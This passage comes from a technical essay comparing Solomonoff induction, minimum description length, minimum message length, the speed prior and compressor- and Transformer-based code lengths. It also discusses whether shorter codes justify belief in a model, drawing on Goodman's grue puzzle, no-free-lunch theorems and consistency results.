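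If the next digit is a 1 after all, the special input no longer matches the data, and the two machines make identical forecasts from then on. Because of its mistake, the second machine uses about 5 bits more than the first. The usual reply to the problem of choice is that P_Sol converges to the true probabilities on any machine if a computable distribution generates the data, so different versions eventually agree with probability 1. But someone could equally well have built in a change after a thousand or a million ones, and no finite amount of data rules out all such machines. Sterkenburg adds that any two versions of P_Sol fail to converge to the same forecasts on some sequences. This is consistent with the convergence theorem because those sequences together have probability zero under every computable distribution.

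One could instead look for machines that are natural in some sense that excludes built-in surprises. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Marcus Hutter, one of the main defenders of Solomonoff induction, calls formally identifying natural machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest. He also makes the more modest suggestion of listing properties that a natural machine should have and proving that at least one machine has them all. Even this would not show that all machines with those properties make similar forecasts from little data.

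### The ideal and its approximations

The two main objections to Solomonoff induction are that its forecasts depend on the choice of universal machine and that they are uncomputable. Defenders reply to the first that forecasts based on different machines converge, and to the second that computable approximations exist. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies are in tension, because the convergence does not carry over to the approximations.

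Two predictors that could both serve as approximations to P_Sol can disagree permanently, even on data from a computable source. Let A be any computable predictor, and let z be a computable sequence on which A never gives the next digit a probability above 1/2. Let B be the equal mixture of A and the distribution that gives z probability 1. Then B is also computable. From the eleventh digit of z onward, B gives each digit a probability of at least 0.999, while A gives it at most 1/2.

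Part of the convergence still holds for computable mixtures. Two computable mixtures that both give positive weight to a distribution will agree in the long run, with probability 1, on data from that distribution. This is a standard result about Bayesian mixtures and does not involve universal machines. But the agreement depends on which distributions the two mixtures share. Anyone who relies on it has to say which sources are covered, and so has to choose a model class, as a user of NML does.

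In 1997 Solomonoff proposed his probabilities, despite their uncomputability, as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data, including those that fall short of it. Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, which studies norms of rationality that no limited reasoner can satisfy but that people might still try to approach. A program can approximate P_Sol by running all inputs up to some length for a limited time and predicting from the outputs. Its forecasts approach those of P_Sol as the length and time limits increase.

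According to Sterkenburg, this notion of approximation is too permissive, because every computable predictor meets it for some universal machine and some limits. One example is a predictor that always gives a 1 a probability of 0.9. We can build a universal machine on which inputs that start with 0 generate data from this predictor, and inputs that start with 1 run an ordinary universal machine after a long delay. If we stop the computation before the delay is over, only the programs for this predictor have printed anything, so the constant forecast of 0.9 counts as an approximation to a version of P_Sol. Whatever methods machine learning researchers had developed, we could therefore describe them as progress towards Solomonoff's ideal.

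The construction chooses the machine to suit the method. If one fixes the machine first, perhaps as an ordinary programming language, the constant forecaster no longer qualifies, and increasing the time limit does bring in new patterns. This is a fair reply, but it again requires choosing a machine, and Solomonoff's theorems give no reason to prefer one because they hold for every universal machine. They also don't establish which of two approximations will forecast better in the next thousand rounds. No computable approximation learns all computable patterns, which is the property that made P_Sol attractive.

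Sterkenburg argues that what remains is the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and then asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Every computable predictor corresponds to some code and favours whatever is short in that code, and the theory of P_Sol does not determine which computable code measures simplicity correctly. A defender who adds that simpler hypotheses should get larger weights therefore still needs a way to choose the code. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) had already argued that the supposed preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness.

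Mingard and colleagues recently found that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute simple functions. The probability of a function is roughly 2 to the power of minus its complexity, as measured by a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which is common in file compressors. They used this measure as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity and saw a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may matter, but thinks it more informative to say that the networks are biased towards functions this particular compressor can shorten, and then to ask which kinds of data that bias suits.

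### Is NML an approximation or an alternative?

Li and Vitányi present minimum description length as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's method. They start from Bayes' rule, by which the most probable hypothesis H given data D is the one that minimises

−log P(H) − log P(D | H).

The derivation replaces the unknown prior P(H) with 2^(−K(H)), so the first term becomes the length of the shortest program for H. Because K(H) is uncomputable, the derivation then replaces it with the length of H in some computable code. For a smooth class with k parameters, this leads to Rissanen's penalty of ½ k log n bits. The result is a two-part code that picks one hypothesis, whereas P_Sol averages over all of them and NML does neither.

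An investigator has to make the choices that matter in practice when replacing K(H) with a computable code. Li and Vitányi illustrate this with a program that learned one person's handwriting from 186 drawings of 62 letters and digits. They chose the spacing between sampled points along each stroke by minimising twice the number of points in the stored patterns plus the number of points in the drawings that the program misread. They doubled the first number because the patterns' coordinates took up twice as much memory in C as the drawings' coordinates. The best spacing by this measure was 8 units, at which the program read 98.2% of the drawings correctly. On 62 new drawings by the same person, it made no mistakes at spacings of 5, 6 and 7.

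The criterion came close to the best choice. But the idea of counting points, and counting some of them twice, did not come from the universal prior. The success is evidence for balancing the size of a model against its errors, and it does not depend on P_Sol.

Li and Vitányi also count maximum likelihood as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's method, along with the maximum entropy principle and E. Mark Gold's procedure of going through a list of rules and guessing the first that fits the data. If "approximation" covers both maximum likelihood and the methods designed to prevent it from overfitting, we can infer little from the label about how well NML will predict.

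Barron, Rissanen and colleagues say that they seek the best description "only relative to a given list of models", rather than among all computable distributions. The main result they took from the algorithmic theory is that no algorithm can find the best model of the data among all computable ones. Grünwald and Vitányi add that most Bayesian work treats a distribution as an expression of someone's degrees of belief, whereas MDL treats it only as a language for describing regularities in the data.

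The mathematics mostly supports the view that NML is an alternative to Solomonoff induction rather than an approximation to it. An approximation should get closer to its target with more effort, but enlarging the model class can move unweighted NML further from P_Sol. NML also exactly minimises worst-case regret relative to its model class, and this property does not depend on the existence of universal machines. P_Sol lacks this property for coin tossing, where its worst-case regret can exceed the minimum by an amount that depends on the machine.

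Weighted lists of classes are closer to Solomonoff's idea. If we represent each class by a mixture over its members and average these mixtures with fixed weights, we get a single computable distribution for sequences of every length. It is one of the distributions that P_Sol dominates, and each class we add includes more of the others in the average. By Putnam's argument, however, no program could add classes so that every computable distribution was eventually included and nothing else was. Someone has to decide which class to add next, and in practice they base the choice on the subject matter.

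The two methods also suit different questions. In the reanalysis of choices between earlier and later payments, Cueva wanted to know whether hyperbolic discounting or constant sensitivity better explained the participants' behaviour. Comparing the stochastic complexities of the two theories answers that question directly. Solomonoff induction averages its forecasts over all programs, so it could predict the next choice very well without showing which theory was better.

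Solomonoff's predictor has the clearest advantage when every model class on the list is wrong, as may happen with the digits of π. A forecaster using NML then has to suspect a pattern and add a class that contains it. P_Sol works without this step, but a computer approximating it would have to find the program for π among some 2^1000 others of the same length.

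## Ideal two-part codes, message length, time limits and trained compressors

Solomonoff's predictor never settles on one explanation of the data. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use program lengths to choose a single hypothesis instead. Their rule, ideal MDL, selects the hypothesis H that minimises

K(H) + K(D | H),

where D is the data and K(D | H) is the length of the shortest program that prints D when it receives H as an extra input. If several hypotheses tie, the rule selects the one with the smallest K(H).

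### Agreement with Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule minimises −log P(H) − log P(D | H). With the prior 2^(−K(H)), the first term is K(H). The second term can differ greatly from K(D | H), because a program that prints D given H may use regularities in D that H ignores.

Suppose the data are 1,000 zeros and the hypotheses are a fair coin and a coin that always gives 0, each with prior probability 1/2. Under Bayes's rule, the total code length is 1,001 bits with the fair coin and 1 bit with the other. But a short program can print 1,000 zeros whichever coin it receives as input, so ideal MDL gives the two coins about the same total. Vitányi and Li give a similar example and find the tie intuitively wrong. The same thing happens with any data if we allow an empty hypothesis, which takes almost no bits to describe and leaves K(D) bits for the data. No other hypothesis can bring the total more than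 a constant below K(D), so ideal MDL can always choose the empty one.

Vitányi and Li therefore require the data to be typical of the hypothesis, and the hypothesis to be typical of the prior. D is typical of H if −log P(D | H) is at most K(D | H), up to a constant, which means that no program can describe D much more briefly than the code of H does. The 1,000 zeros are not typical of the fair coin. When both conditions hold,

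K(D | H) + K(H) − α ≤ −log P(D | H) − log P(H) ≤ K(D | H) + K(H),

where α is the number of bits needed to describe the prior and the distribution that H specifies. If we consider only hypotheses that meet the conditions, the one that ideal MDL selects has a posterior probability at least 2^(−α) times that of Bayes's choice.

With an α of 30 bits, this would still allow a factor of a billion, but the bound is looser than necessary. The programs considered in K(D | H) are given H and can compute its distribution, so with the prior 2^(−K(H)) the two totals agree up to a constant. That prior also makes every hypothesis typical. Data that come from H are usually typical of it, since the chance that a program saves more than log n bits over the code of H is at most 1/n.

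Under these conditions, ideal MDL in effect minimises K(H) − log P(D | H). This uses the same weighting by program length that turned the class of all computable distributions into Kolmogorov complexity, and it is just as uncomputable. Unlike NML, ideal MDL gives each hypothesis a separate code length, so it can select a simple pattern even if the pattern belongs to no model class that the investigator thought of. It can still choose a false hypothesis when the data are unusual. If a fair coin produced 1,000 zeros, ideal MDL would choose the coin that always gives 0. Vitányi and Li accept this, and write that "there are only data and no true hypothesis for ideal MDL".

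### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974, Kolmogorov proposed a form of model selection that does not use probabilities at all. A hypothesis about a string x is a finite set S of strings that contains x. Describing the set takes K(S) bits, and pointing out x among its members takes log |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. For every limit α on the first number, the structure function gives the smallest possible value of the second:

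h(α) = min log |S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

The table lists four sets that contain Grünwald's disorderly sequence of 10,000 digits with 2,000 ones, which is assumed to have no other regularity. The first column of numbers uses the self-delimiting code for 10,000 from above and leaves out a few fixed instructions.

| Set | Bits to describe the set | Bits to point out x | Total |
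|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 10,000 digits | 22 | 10,000 | 10,022 |
| Those with exactly 2,000 ones | 35 | 7,213 | 7,248 |
| One of 1,024 equal parts of the previous set | 45 | 7,203 | 7,248 |
| x alone | 7,248 | 0 | 7,248 |

Using 13 more bits to state the number of ones saves 2,787 bits in the second part. Narrowing the set further doesn't shorten the total, because each halving adds one bit to say which half contains x and saves one bit in identifying x. The simplest set whose total reaches K(x) is called the minimal sufficient statistic. Here it is the set of strings with 2,000 ones. The 35 bits that describe this set are the structure in x, and the 7,213 bits that identify x within it are noise.

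This split depends on the individual sequence, unlike the split based on COMP, which is the same for all sequences of this length. For 2,500 repetitions of 0001, the set containing only this sequence has a very short description, so no noise remains.

The number of bits by which x is simpler than a typical member of S, log |S| − K(x | S), is its randomness deficiency, and a small deficiency means a good fit. In the set of all strings, x has a deficiency of about 2,774 bits. In the other three sets it is close to zero. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the smallest deficiency within a limit of α is

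h(α) + α − K(x),

up to errors of order log n in both α and the value. With a limit of 22 bits, this gives 10,022 − 7,248 = 2,774 in the example. Minimising the code length within a limit therefore also gives nearly the best fit. This is certain for every individual string, whether or not any of the sets describes a true source.

The converse is false. If we add one long, complicated and unrelated string to the set of all strings with 2,000 ones, x remains just as typical, but the set takes many more bits to describe.

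Up to errors of order log n, the structure function h(α) is also the smallest total log loss on x of any forecaster with a description of α bits. This is because any set S containing x gives a forecaster whose total loss on x is exactly log |S|. It assigns each possible next digit a probability equal to the share of the remaining members of S that continue with that digit. Conversely, the strings on which a given forecaster loses at most m bits form a set with at most 2^m members.

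For some strings, the total h(α) + α stays far above K(x) until α is large and then drops abruptly. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that essentially every non-increasing shape of this total occurs for some string. A slightly more complex hypothesis can therefore fit perfectly where all simpler ones fit badly, and the investigator may have no warning. A program can approach h(α) from above, as it can K, but it cannot approach the smallest deficiency steadily from above or from below, so an investigator may have found the best set without being able to tell how well it fits.

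Rissanen made a computable version of the structure function for ordinary model classes. The first part of the code names a cell in a grid of parameter values, and the second part encodes the data with the distribution at the centre of that cell. For coin tossing, the cells can be equal intervals of the angle introduced earlier, because equal steps in that angle separate coins that are about equally easy to tell apart. With 10,000 tosses and 16 cells, naming a cell takes 4 bits, and encoding the data with the central coin can take about 70 bits more than with the best coin. With 1,024 cells, this excess is close to zero, but naming a cell takes 10 bits.

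The best compromise is about 157 cells, where naming a cell takes 7.3 bits and the excess is at most 0.7 bits. Grünwald's disorderly sequence then takes about 7,227 bits, one more than its stochastic complexity. This version is easy to compute, but the 7.3 bits of structure again depend only on the class and the length of the data.

### Shorter codes with worse hypotheses

In practice, a search for the shortest two-part code has to stop early. Adriaans and Vitányi show in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* that finding a shorter code along the way does not always give a better hypothesis. They compare the search to solving a jigsaw puzzle, where sorting the pieces by colour brings matching ones together, but sorting them by shape creates an order that the solver soon has to undo.

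In the example above, a search might first find a program of 3,000 bits, 2,965 more than necessary, for the set of strings with 2,000 ones. The total is 10,213 bits. The search might then find the 22-bit description of the set of all strings, for a total of 10,022 bits. This code is 191 bits shorter, but the fit is 2,774 bits worse. The search replaced a good set with a worse one because the program it had found for the good set was too long.

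Adriaans and Vitányi prove that the fit does improve if the new code is shorter by more than this unnecessary length plus a margin (10 log n bits for a single string). However, checking this condition requires K(S), which no program can compute in general. A search that runs all programs in parallel eventually finds the shortest code, and with it a set that fits almost as well as any within the limit, but nothing indicates when it has done so.

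An unfinished search still provides some information, because the deficiency plus K(x) is at most the current code length, up to a constant. Minimising an estimate of the deficiency itself can mislead, because such estimates approach the deficiency from below, and a set may look good only because the program has not yet found the regularity that the set misses. NML avoids both problems when COMP is computable, because the investigator compares finished code lengths instead of the best found so far.

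### Minimum message length

Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced minimum message length (MML) in 1968, ten years before Rissanen's 1978 paper. It is also a two-part code, but it requires a prior over the members of the model class. In the strict version, sender and receiver divide all possible data sets into groups beforehand and choose one parameter value for each group. A message names the group and then encodes the data with its parameter value. Makalic and Schmidt (2026), in *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML*, write the length of the message for data x in group j as

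−log q(j) − log P(x | θ(j)),

where q(j) is the probability that the code gives to the group. Strict MML chooses the groups, their probabilities and their parameter values to minimise the average of this length, taking the data to come from the mixture with the chosen prior.

Makalic and Schmidt show that for coin tossing each group is an unbroken range of counts. Ten tosses have eleven possible counts and therefore only 1,024 divisions to compare. With a uniform prior, this is one of the two best, and the other is its mirror image:

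| Number of ones | Coin named | Bits to name it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ = 0 | 3.46 |
| 1 to 4 | θ = 0.25 | 1.46 |
| 5 to 9 | θ = 0.7 | 1.14 |
| 10 | θ = 1 | 3.46 |

The code rounds to one of only four coins because naming more would lengthen the average message. MML gives the investigator a definite hypothesis, stated as precisely as ten tosses justify, and a prior can give favoured hypotheses shorter names. NML lacks both of these features of program-length codes because it encodes the data without naming a member of the class.

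| Code for ten tosses | Average length under the uniform prior (bits) | Smallest regret (bits) | Largest regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict MML | 8.63 | 1.14 | 3.46 |
| NML | 8.66 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Mixture with a uniform prior | 8.45 | 1.44 | 3.46 |

Strict MML beats NML by only 0.03 bits on average, even under the prior strict MML was designed for. NML's largest regret is 1.24 bits smaller, as expected from Shtarkov's theorem. The mixture has the smallest average code length of any code under this prior, but it does not identify a particular coin. For larger problems, strict MML remains computable if there are finitely many possible data sets and the probabilities are computable, but the number of groupings soon becomes enormous.

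The title of Makalic and Schmidt's paper, which first appeared in May 2026, suggests a closer connection between strict MML and NML than the theorems provide. In place of the average length, the paper minimises

(1/τ) · log E[2^(τL)],

where L is the message length, E is the average over data from the mixture, and τ is a positive number that sets how heavily long messages count. As τ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. For moderate τ, it is the largest average length that an opponent can achieve by changing the distribution of the data, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the mixture. As τ grows without limit, only the longest message matters.

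This last case is not NML. For ten tosses, the longest message must be at least 10 bits, and the only code that achieves 10 writes each sequence out in full, which is the same as always naming the fair coin. To obtain NML, Makalic and Schmidt also replace the message length with the regret and allow all codes, not just two-part codes. The limit is then the worst-case regret, which NML minimises if COMP is finite. The result puts the average and the worst case on a single scale, but the step to NML again uses Shtarkov's theorem, and strict MML does not become NML as τ increases.

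### Charging for running time

Leonid Levin's measure Kt avoids the halting problem by adding a charge for time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log t, over programs p that print x and stop after t steps.

Doubling the running time therefore adds as much as lengthening the program by one bit. This makes Kt computable. A program that contains x literally gives an upper bound, B, on Kt. A program p can improve on B only if it stops within 2^(B − |p|) steps, so each program need only run that long. Running all 2^l programs of length l then takes at most 2^B steps, and running those of all lengths takes at most B · 2^B. For the forty patients' record, B might be 50, and the search would take up to about 5.6 × 10^16 steps. For 10,000 digits, the search is infeasible.

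Like K, and unlike NML for a fixed class, Kt covers patterns that nobody listed beforehand. If a 1,000-bit program prints 10,000 digits of π in 10^8 steps, its running time adds only 27 bits, so Kt is at most 1,027. The time term matters for patterns that are hard to compute. If a program needs 2^10,000 steps to print 10,000 digits, its running time alone adds 10,000 bits, so its output does not count as simple under Kt.

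Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior uses the same idea for prediction. It runs programs in rounds, and in round i it gives each program p a total of 2^(i − |p|) steps. The probability of x is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the first sum is over rounds and the second is over the programs that print x within their allowance for that round. All rounds after the i-th together contribute at most 2^(−i), so a program can compute S(x) to any accuracy. A program p that needs t steps first succeeds in about round |p| + log t, and therefore contributes about 2^(−2|p|)/t. The predictor's total loss on x is then at most about

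2|p| + log t.

For 10,000 digits of π this is about 2,027 bits, compared with at most 1,000 for Solomonoff's predictor and about 10,000 for NML with coin tossing. The speed prior is computable, so by Putnam's argument it must fail on some computable sequences. Candidates are sequences whose computation time doubles with every digit, because log t then grows by one bit per digit and the bound becomes worthless.

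The speed prior also counts program length twice. Nearly all sequences of n fair-coin tosses have no program much shorter than n bits, so the prior assigns them a code length of about 2n bits, although writing them out takes only n. The NML code length for coin tossing never exceeds n + COMP bits. The speed prior suits patterns that a short program can compute quickly, but most statistical data contain a lot of noise.

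### File compressors and neural networks

Programmers who need an estimate of K quickly usually run a file compressor. One kind of Lempel–Ziv coding cuts the data into phrases, each made of an earlier phrase and one new symbol, and encodes each phrase as the earlier phrase's number and the new symbol. If the source has stable statistics, the code length per symbol approaches the source's entropy rate as the data grow, without a choice of model class or Markov order. This convergence can be slow. A row of 10,000 zeros breaks into 141 phrases (0, 00, 000 and so on) and takes roughly 1,000 bits to encode, while its stochastic complexity relative to coin tossing is 7 bits. Like NML for Markov chains, Lempel–Ziv coding also fails to compress the digits of π. Sterkenburg objects that using the compressed length as a proxy for K replaces simplicity with whatever a particular compressor can shorten.

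A neural network can represent many more patterns, but an honest code length has to include a description of its weights. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, study codes that first describe a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and then use it to encode the correct labels for a list of inputs. They prove that some ways of encoding the weights are asymptotically optimal. As the network's layers and context grow, the shortest code length comes down to at most

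min over f of [K(f) − log P(labels | inputs, f)],

up to a constant, where f ranges over all computable rules for predicting the labels. In the proof, the Transformer imitates a universal machine and the weight code charges only for that machine's program. The constant does not depend on the data, but it may matter a great deal if there are few data.

They also constructed a code length that ordinary training methods can try to minimise, and tested it on deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A Transformer that started from weights set by hand needed about 870 bits for its weights and was right on all the test strings, which were longer than those used in training. Training with the same objective from random weights did not find this simple solution, even though it scored better on the objective. The resulting network needed 2.8 million bits and fitted the training data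 perfectly, but was right on only 60% of the longer strings, compared with 56% after standard training.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers the common practice of penalising large weights during training. The theorem is about Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with weights stored to a fixed precision δ. Take the smallest sum of |weight|^p that allows such a network to compute a function f, for a fixed p of at least 1, and divide it by δ^p. The ratio of this number to

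K(f) / log K(f)

approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The logarithm comes from the positions of the non-zero weights. Each weight can take only a fixed number of values, but stating where m non-zero weights are in a large network takes about m log m bits. A network can therefore store a long program in relatively few weights by choosing their positions.

For a program of 2^20 bits, the formula suggests roughly 52,000 weights of size δ. The construction in Musat's proof would use about 387,000, because it replaces log K, which is 20 at this size, with log K − 4 log log K, which is about 2.7. The two expressions agree closely only for far longer programs. The right strength for the penalty also depends on the length of the best possible code, which nobody knows in advance.

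No program can compute the smallest weight sum in general, because such a program would also compute a lower bound on K that grows without limit, which is impossible. The theorem also covers only the best possible network, which training may not find. In the parity test by Shaw and colleagues, the trained network's description was about 3,000 times as long as that of the network with weights set by hand.

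## Whether a shorter code is a reason to believe a model

All the methods compared so far favour short descriptions, though they measure length differently. It is not obvious why someone who wants to predict new data should care how briefly a code describes the old data. For stochastic complexity, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The investigator fixed the model classes before seeing the data.
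2. Class A gives the data a shorter NML code than class B does.
3. A shorter code shows that A has captured more of the regularity in the data.
4. Regularity that a class has captured is likely to continue.
5. Therefore A should guide predictions, rather than B.

Of the four premises, only the second can be checked by calculation alone, and the calculation can go wrong. Grünwald traces many poor results with MDL to using the large-sample formula for COMP on a small sample, or to cutting off the parameter range at an arbitrary value when COMP is infinite.

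### Classes chosen after the fact

In *Less Is More, or Ecce data!*, a 1999 review of Rissanen's book *Stochastic Complexity in Statistical Inquiry*, Shalizi objects that nothing in the MDL principle stops an investigator from using a new code on every occasion. Each code could give the data at hand a very short description but be useless except as a summary. Shalizi does not think Rissanen would approve of this, but says he has "left himself no way to rebuke it".

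The book appeared in 1989, before Rissanen adopted NML, and part of the objection concerns codes for the members of a class, which NML does not require. But the investigator still chooses the class, and tailoring it to the data can be harder to notice than in the earlier single-member example. Suppose someone sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, then adds to the coin-tossing class a distribution that gives exactly that sequence probability 1. COMP rises by only about 0.01 bits, but the stochastic complexity of the tosses falls from about 10,000 bits to about 7.

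The natural reply is that the choice of class must also be encoded, and describing the added distribution takes about as many bits as the tosses. The same accounting applies in the milder case where an investigator tries many codes and reports the shortest. If the data come from a fair coin, a single code fixed in advance has at most a 1 in 32,768 chance of saving 15 bits or more. With 1,000 codes to choose from, the chance of such a saving may be as high as 3%. Adding the 10 bits needed to identify the chosen code removes this advantage.

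But someone could also choose the code for classes after seeing the data, and give a class tailored to the data a one-digit name. Requiring a code for codes moves the problem up a level. A universal programming language does not end the regress, because the length of any one description still depends on the choice of machine.

Shalizi is therefore right that the MDL principle cannot enforce the first premise. Whether the premise holds depends on what the investigator did, and other people can often check this by finding out whether the class was in use before anyone collected the data. If the data suggested the class, the investigator can compare code lengths on new observations, since the code was chosen without them. The tailored distribution above would fail this test almost at once. It predicts each toss with certainty, and the chance that its next 20 predictions are all right is below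 one in a million.

### Whether the measure of regularity is arbitrary

Geoffrey Webb and Pedro Domingos raised two criticisms of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, and Grünwald defends MDL against both. The first is that simplicity is arbitrary, because changing the language can make a complex hypothesis simple.

Grünwald replies that MDL does not allow just any code. If there are finitely many classes and COMP is finite for each, the NML distribution determines every code length, and relabelling the parameters does not change them. This fully answers the criticism about labels, but leaves open which distributions belong together in a class.

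Grünwald's example uses Markov chains of order 1, which have two parameters. The usual simpler class within this one is independent coin tosses, which has one parameter. Another one-parameter choice is the "repetition class", the chains in which a 0 is as likely to be followed by another 0 as a 1 is by another 1. Its parameter is the probability that a digit repeats the one before it.

The two simple classes can give the same data equally short codes and make opposite forecasts. Consider these 21 digits:

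0 11111111 00 11111111 00

Both codes send the first digit literally, which takes one bit. Of the other 20 digits, 16 are ones, so the best coin encodes them in 14.4 bits, and COMP adds 2.7. Sixteen of the 20 also repeat the digit before them, so the best chain in the repetition class needs 14.4 bits too, and COMP again adds 2.7. Both totals are about 18.1 bits, yet the best coin gives the next digit an 80% chance of being a 1, while the best chain gives it an 80% chance of being another 0. COMP cannot separate the classes because the repetition class is coin tossing applied to the same data, recorded as whether each digit repeats the last.

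Grünwald accepts that MDL gives no precise rule for dividing up a large class, and that equally justified divisions may lead to different conclusions from small samples. He adds that every method for selecting both a class and its parameters has this problem. The only alternative is to treat all hypotheses alike, which leads to extreme overfitting. This is a good defence against critics who prefer another method, but it gives no reason to trust one division over another.

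More data usually reduce the problem. If the digits really come from a coin with θ = 0.8, about 68% of them will match the previous digit. The repetition class then needs 0.18 bits more per digit than the coin-tossing class, or 18 bits more after 100 digits. The third premise is therefore sound if "regularity" means regularity that the listed classes can express. Rissanen accepted this restriction. As Grünwald explains Rissanen's view, calling data noisy means only that the current class cannot compress them, though another class might.

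### Simple models of a complex world

The second criticism is that Occam's razor is false. Webb asks, "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Grünwald answers that MDL is a strategy for learning from data, not a claim that simple models are more likely to be true, so it can be clever or stupid but not true or false.

His example is a curve that no polynomial matches exactly, y = exp(x) for x between −1 and 1, observed with noise. MDL selects a low-degree polynomial when there are few observations and higher-degree ones as more arrive, and the selected polynomials get closer and closer to the curve. Suppose the noise has a known standard deviation of 0.5, the values of x are evenly spread, and each extra parameter adds ½ log n bits. We estimate that including the quadratic term then shortens the total code after about 35 observations, and including the cubic term does so after about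 2,800.

The true curve has cubic and higher terms, but with fewer than about 350 observations, the error in estimating the cubic coefficient harms predictions more than leaving the cubic term out. Between 350 and 2,800 observations, including the term would improve predictions, but MDL still tends to omit it. BIC has the same tendency, and the switch distribution was designed to reduce it.

Choosing a class that is too simple also does less damage than choosing one that is too complex. The error of the best fit on past data is a fair guide to its error on future data from the same source when the class is small, but not when the class is very large, even if it contains the truth.

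A shorter code can be a good reason to use a model without being a reason to believe it. Spam filters have worked well with models that treat the words of a message as independent, even though nobody thinks they are. Grünwald considers using such a model awkward for a strict Bayesian, whose prior expresses full confidence that one of the models is true, but not for an MDL user, whose weights need not express a belief.

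### Why the regularity should continue

Even a model chosen only for use has to predict data that do not exist yet. Suppose one class contains ordinary coins and another contains coins whose probability of a 1 changes from θ to 1−θ after toss 10,000. Both classes give every sequence of 10,000 tosses the same maximised likelihood, so they have the same COMP and give each sequence the same stochastic complexity. Both need about 7,226 bits for Grünwald's disorderly sequence with 2,000 ones. But the best-fitting ordinary coin gives a probability of 0.2 that the next toss is a 1, while the best-fitting changing coin gives 0.8.

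The example is a version of Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. Goodman called an object grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. All the emeralds examined before that date are both green and grue, so they fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. One could add bits to the description of the changing coins to name the toss at which they change, but in a language where the changing coins were basic, the ordinary coins would need the extra bits.

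Grünwald says that MDL and other forms of Occam's razor require some assumption, perhaps a very weak one, that future data come from the same source as past data. Some of the same regularities must hold in both, at least with high probability, or no method of inductive inference can be expected to work well. He links this requirement indirectly to Goodman's puzzle.

The no-free-lunch theorems, due mainly to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, make precise why such an assumption is needed. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories, and 128 possible rules for predicting each day from the days before it. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in another three, and three errors in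 the last. If all eight histories are equally probable, every rule has an expected error rate of one half, including the rule that predicts the opposite of whatever has happened so far.

This equality depends on scoring rules by their number of errors. Under log loss, methods that learn from the data do worse than those that don't. If all eight sequences of three binary digits are equally probable, writing them out takes 3 bits, while NML for coin tossing takes 3.60 bits on average, because it gives shorter codes to 000 and 111 and must therefore give longer codes to the other six sequences.

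Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging, because giving all histories equal probability is the same as assuming that a fair coin produces them. Past outcomes then give no information about future ones, so the result assumes that learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude only that no rule that takes only data as input can succeed everywhere. Each such rule must have an inductive bias, which suits some situations and not others.

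Many standard methods, however, take both the data and a model class that the investigator supplies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we can reasonably expect such a method to do as well as possible relative to whatever class it receives. This standard is enough to justify preferring cross-validation to "anti-cross-validation", which selects the model that does worst on the held-out data. It also fits NML closely, because Shtarkov's theorem holds for any class with finite COMP and the inductive assumption lies in the choice of class.

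*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) limits this defence to justification relative to a model class. No class has an absolute justification, because every class does badly in some situations. The fourth premise is therefore an assumption about the subject under study. A geneticist or an economist may have good grounds for it, but those grounds do not come from the code lengths. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is enough to defend such assumptions case by case, without a general principle that the world is suited to induction.

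### What consistency results add

If the assumption behind a class is correct, we would expect MDL to show this eventually. A method is consistent if, given enough data from any distribution under consideration, it learns a good approximation of that distribution. Grünwald treats consistency as a sanity check, since a method that fails even when the true distribution is under consideration shouldn't be trusted when it isn't.

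For a finite list of classes, MDL selection is usually consistent. Grünwald and Roos report that selection with NML, mixtures and the other standard codes eventually settles, with probability 1, on the smallest class that contains the source. Researchers have proved this for independent observations when all the classes are exponential families, and for some more complex classes with dependent data. For infinite lists, the known results typically cover only "almost all" distributions in each class.

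The fair coin is one of the exceptions. Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields showed that MDL can fail to identify it if the list contains Markov chains of every order. The weighted list of Markov chains described earlier shows why. A sequence of 100 million fair tosses very likely contains no repeated block of 60 digits, so some chain of order 60 fits the whole sequence perfectly. The NML code for order 60 takes at most 100 million bits, plus 11.9 bits to name the order. The coin-tossing class takes about 13.9 bits more than 100 million on average, including the one bit that names order 0. MDL therefore usually ranks order 60 above the correct order 0. The mistake does little harm to predictions, because the chain's forecast is still close to 1/2 after a block that has not occurred before.

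Other results concern selecting a single distribution. Barron and Cover proved in 1991 that the distribution selected by a two-part code approaches the true one if the code gives enough weight to distributions near the truth and the sum of the weights stays finite after each weight is raised to some power η below 1. Grünwald and Nishant Mehta later weakened these conditions. They require a modified COMP, in which the likelihoods are raised to the power η, to grow more slowly than n for some η below 1. Grünwald and Roos find it ironic that the same condition with η = 1, which would match the idea of code length exactly, does not guarantee consistency.

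### When every class is wrong

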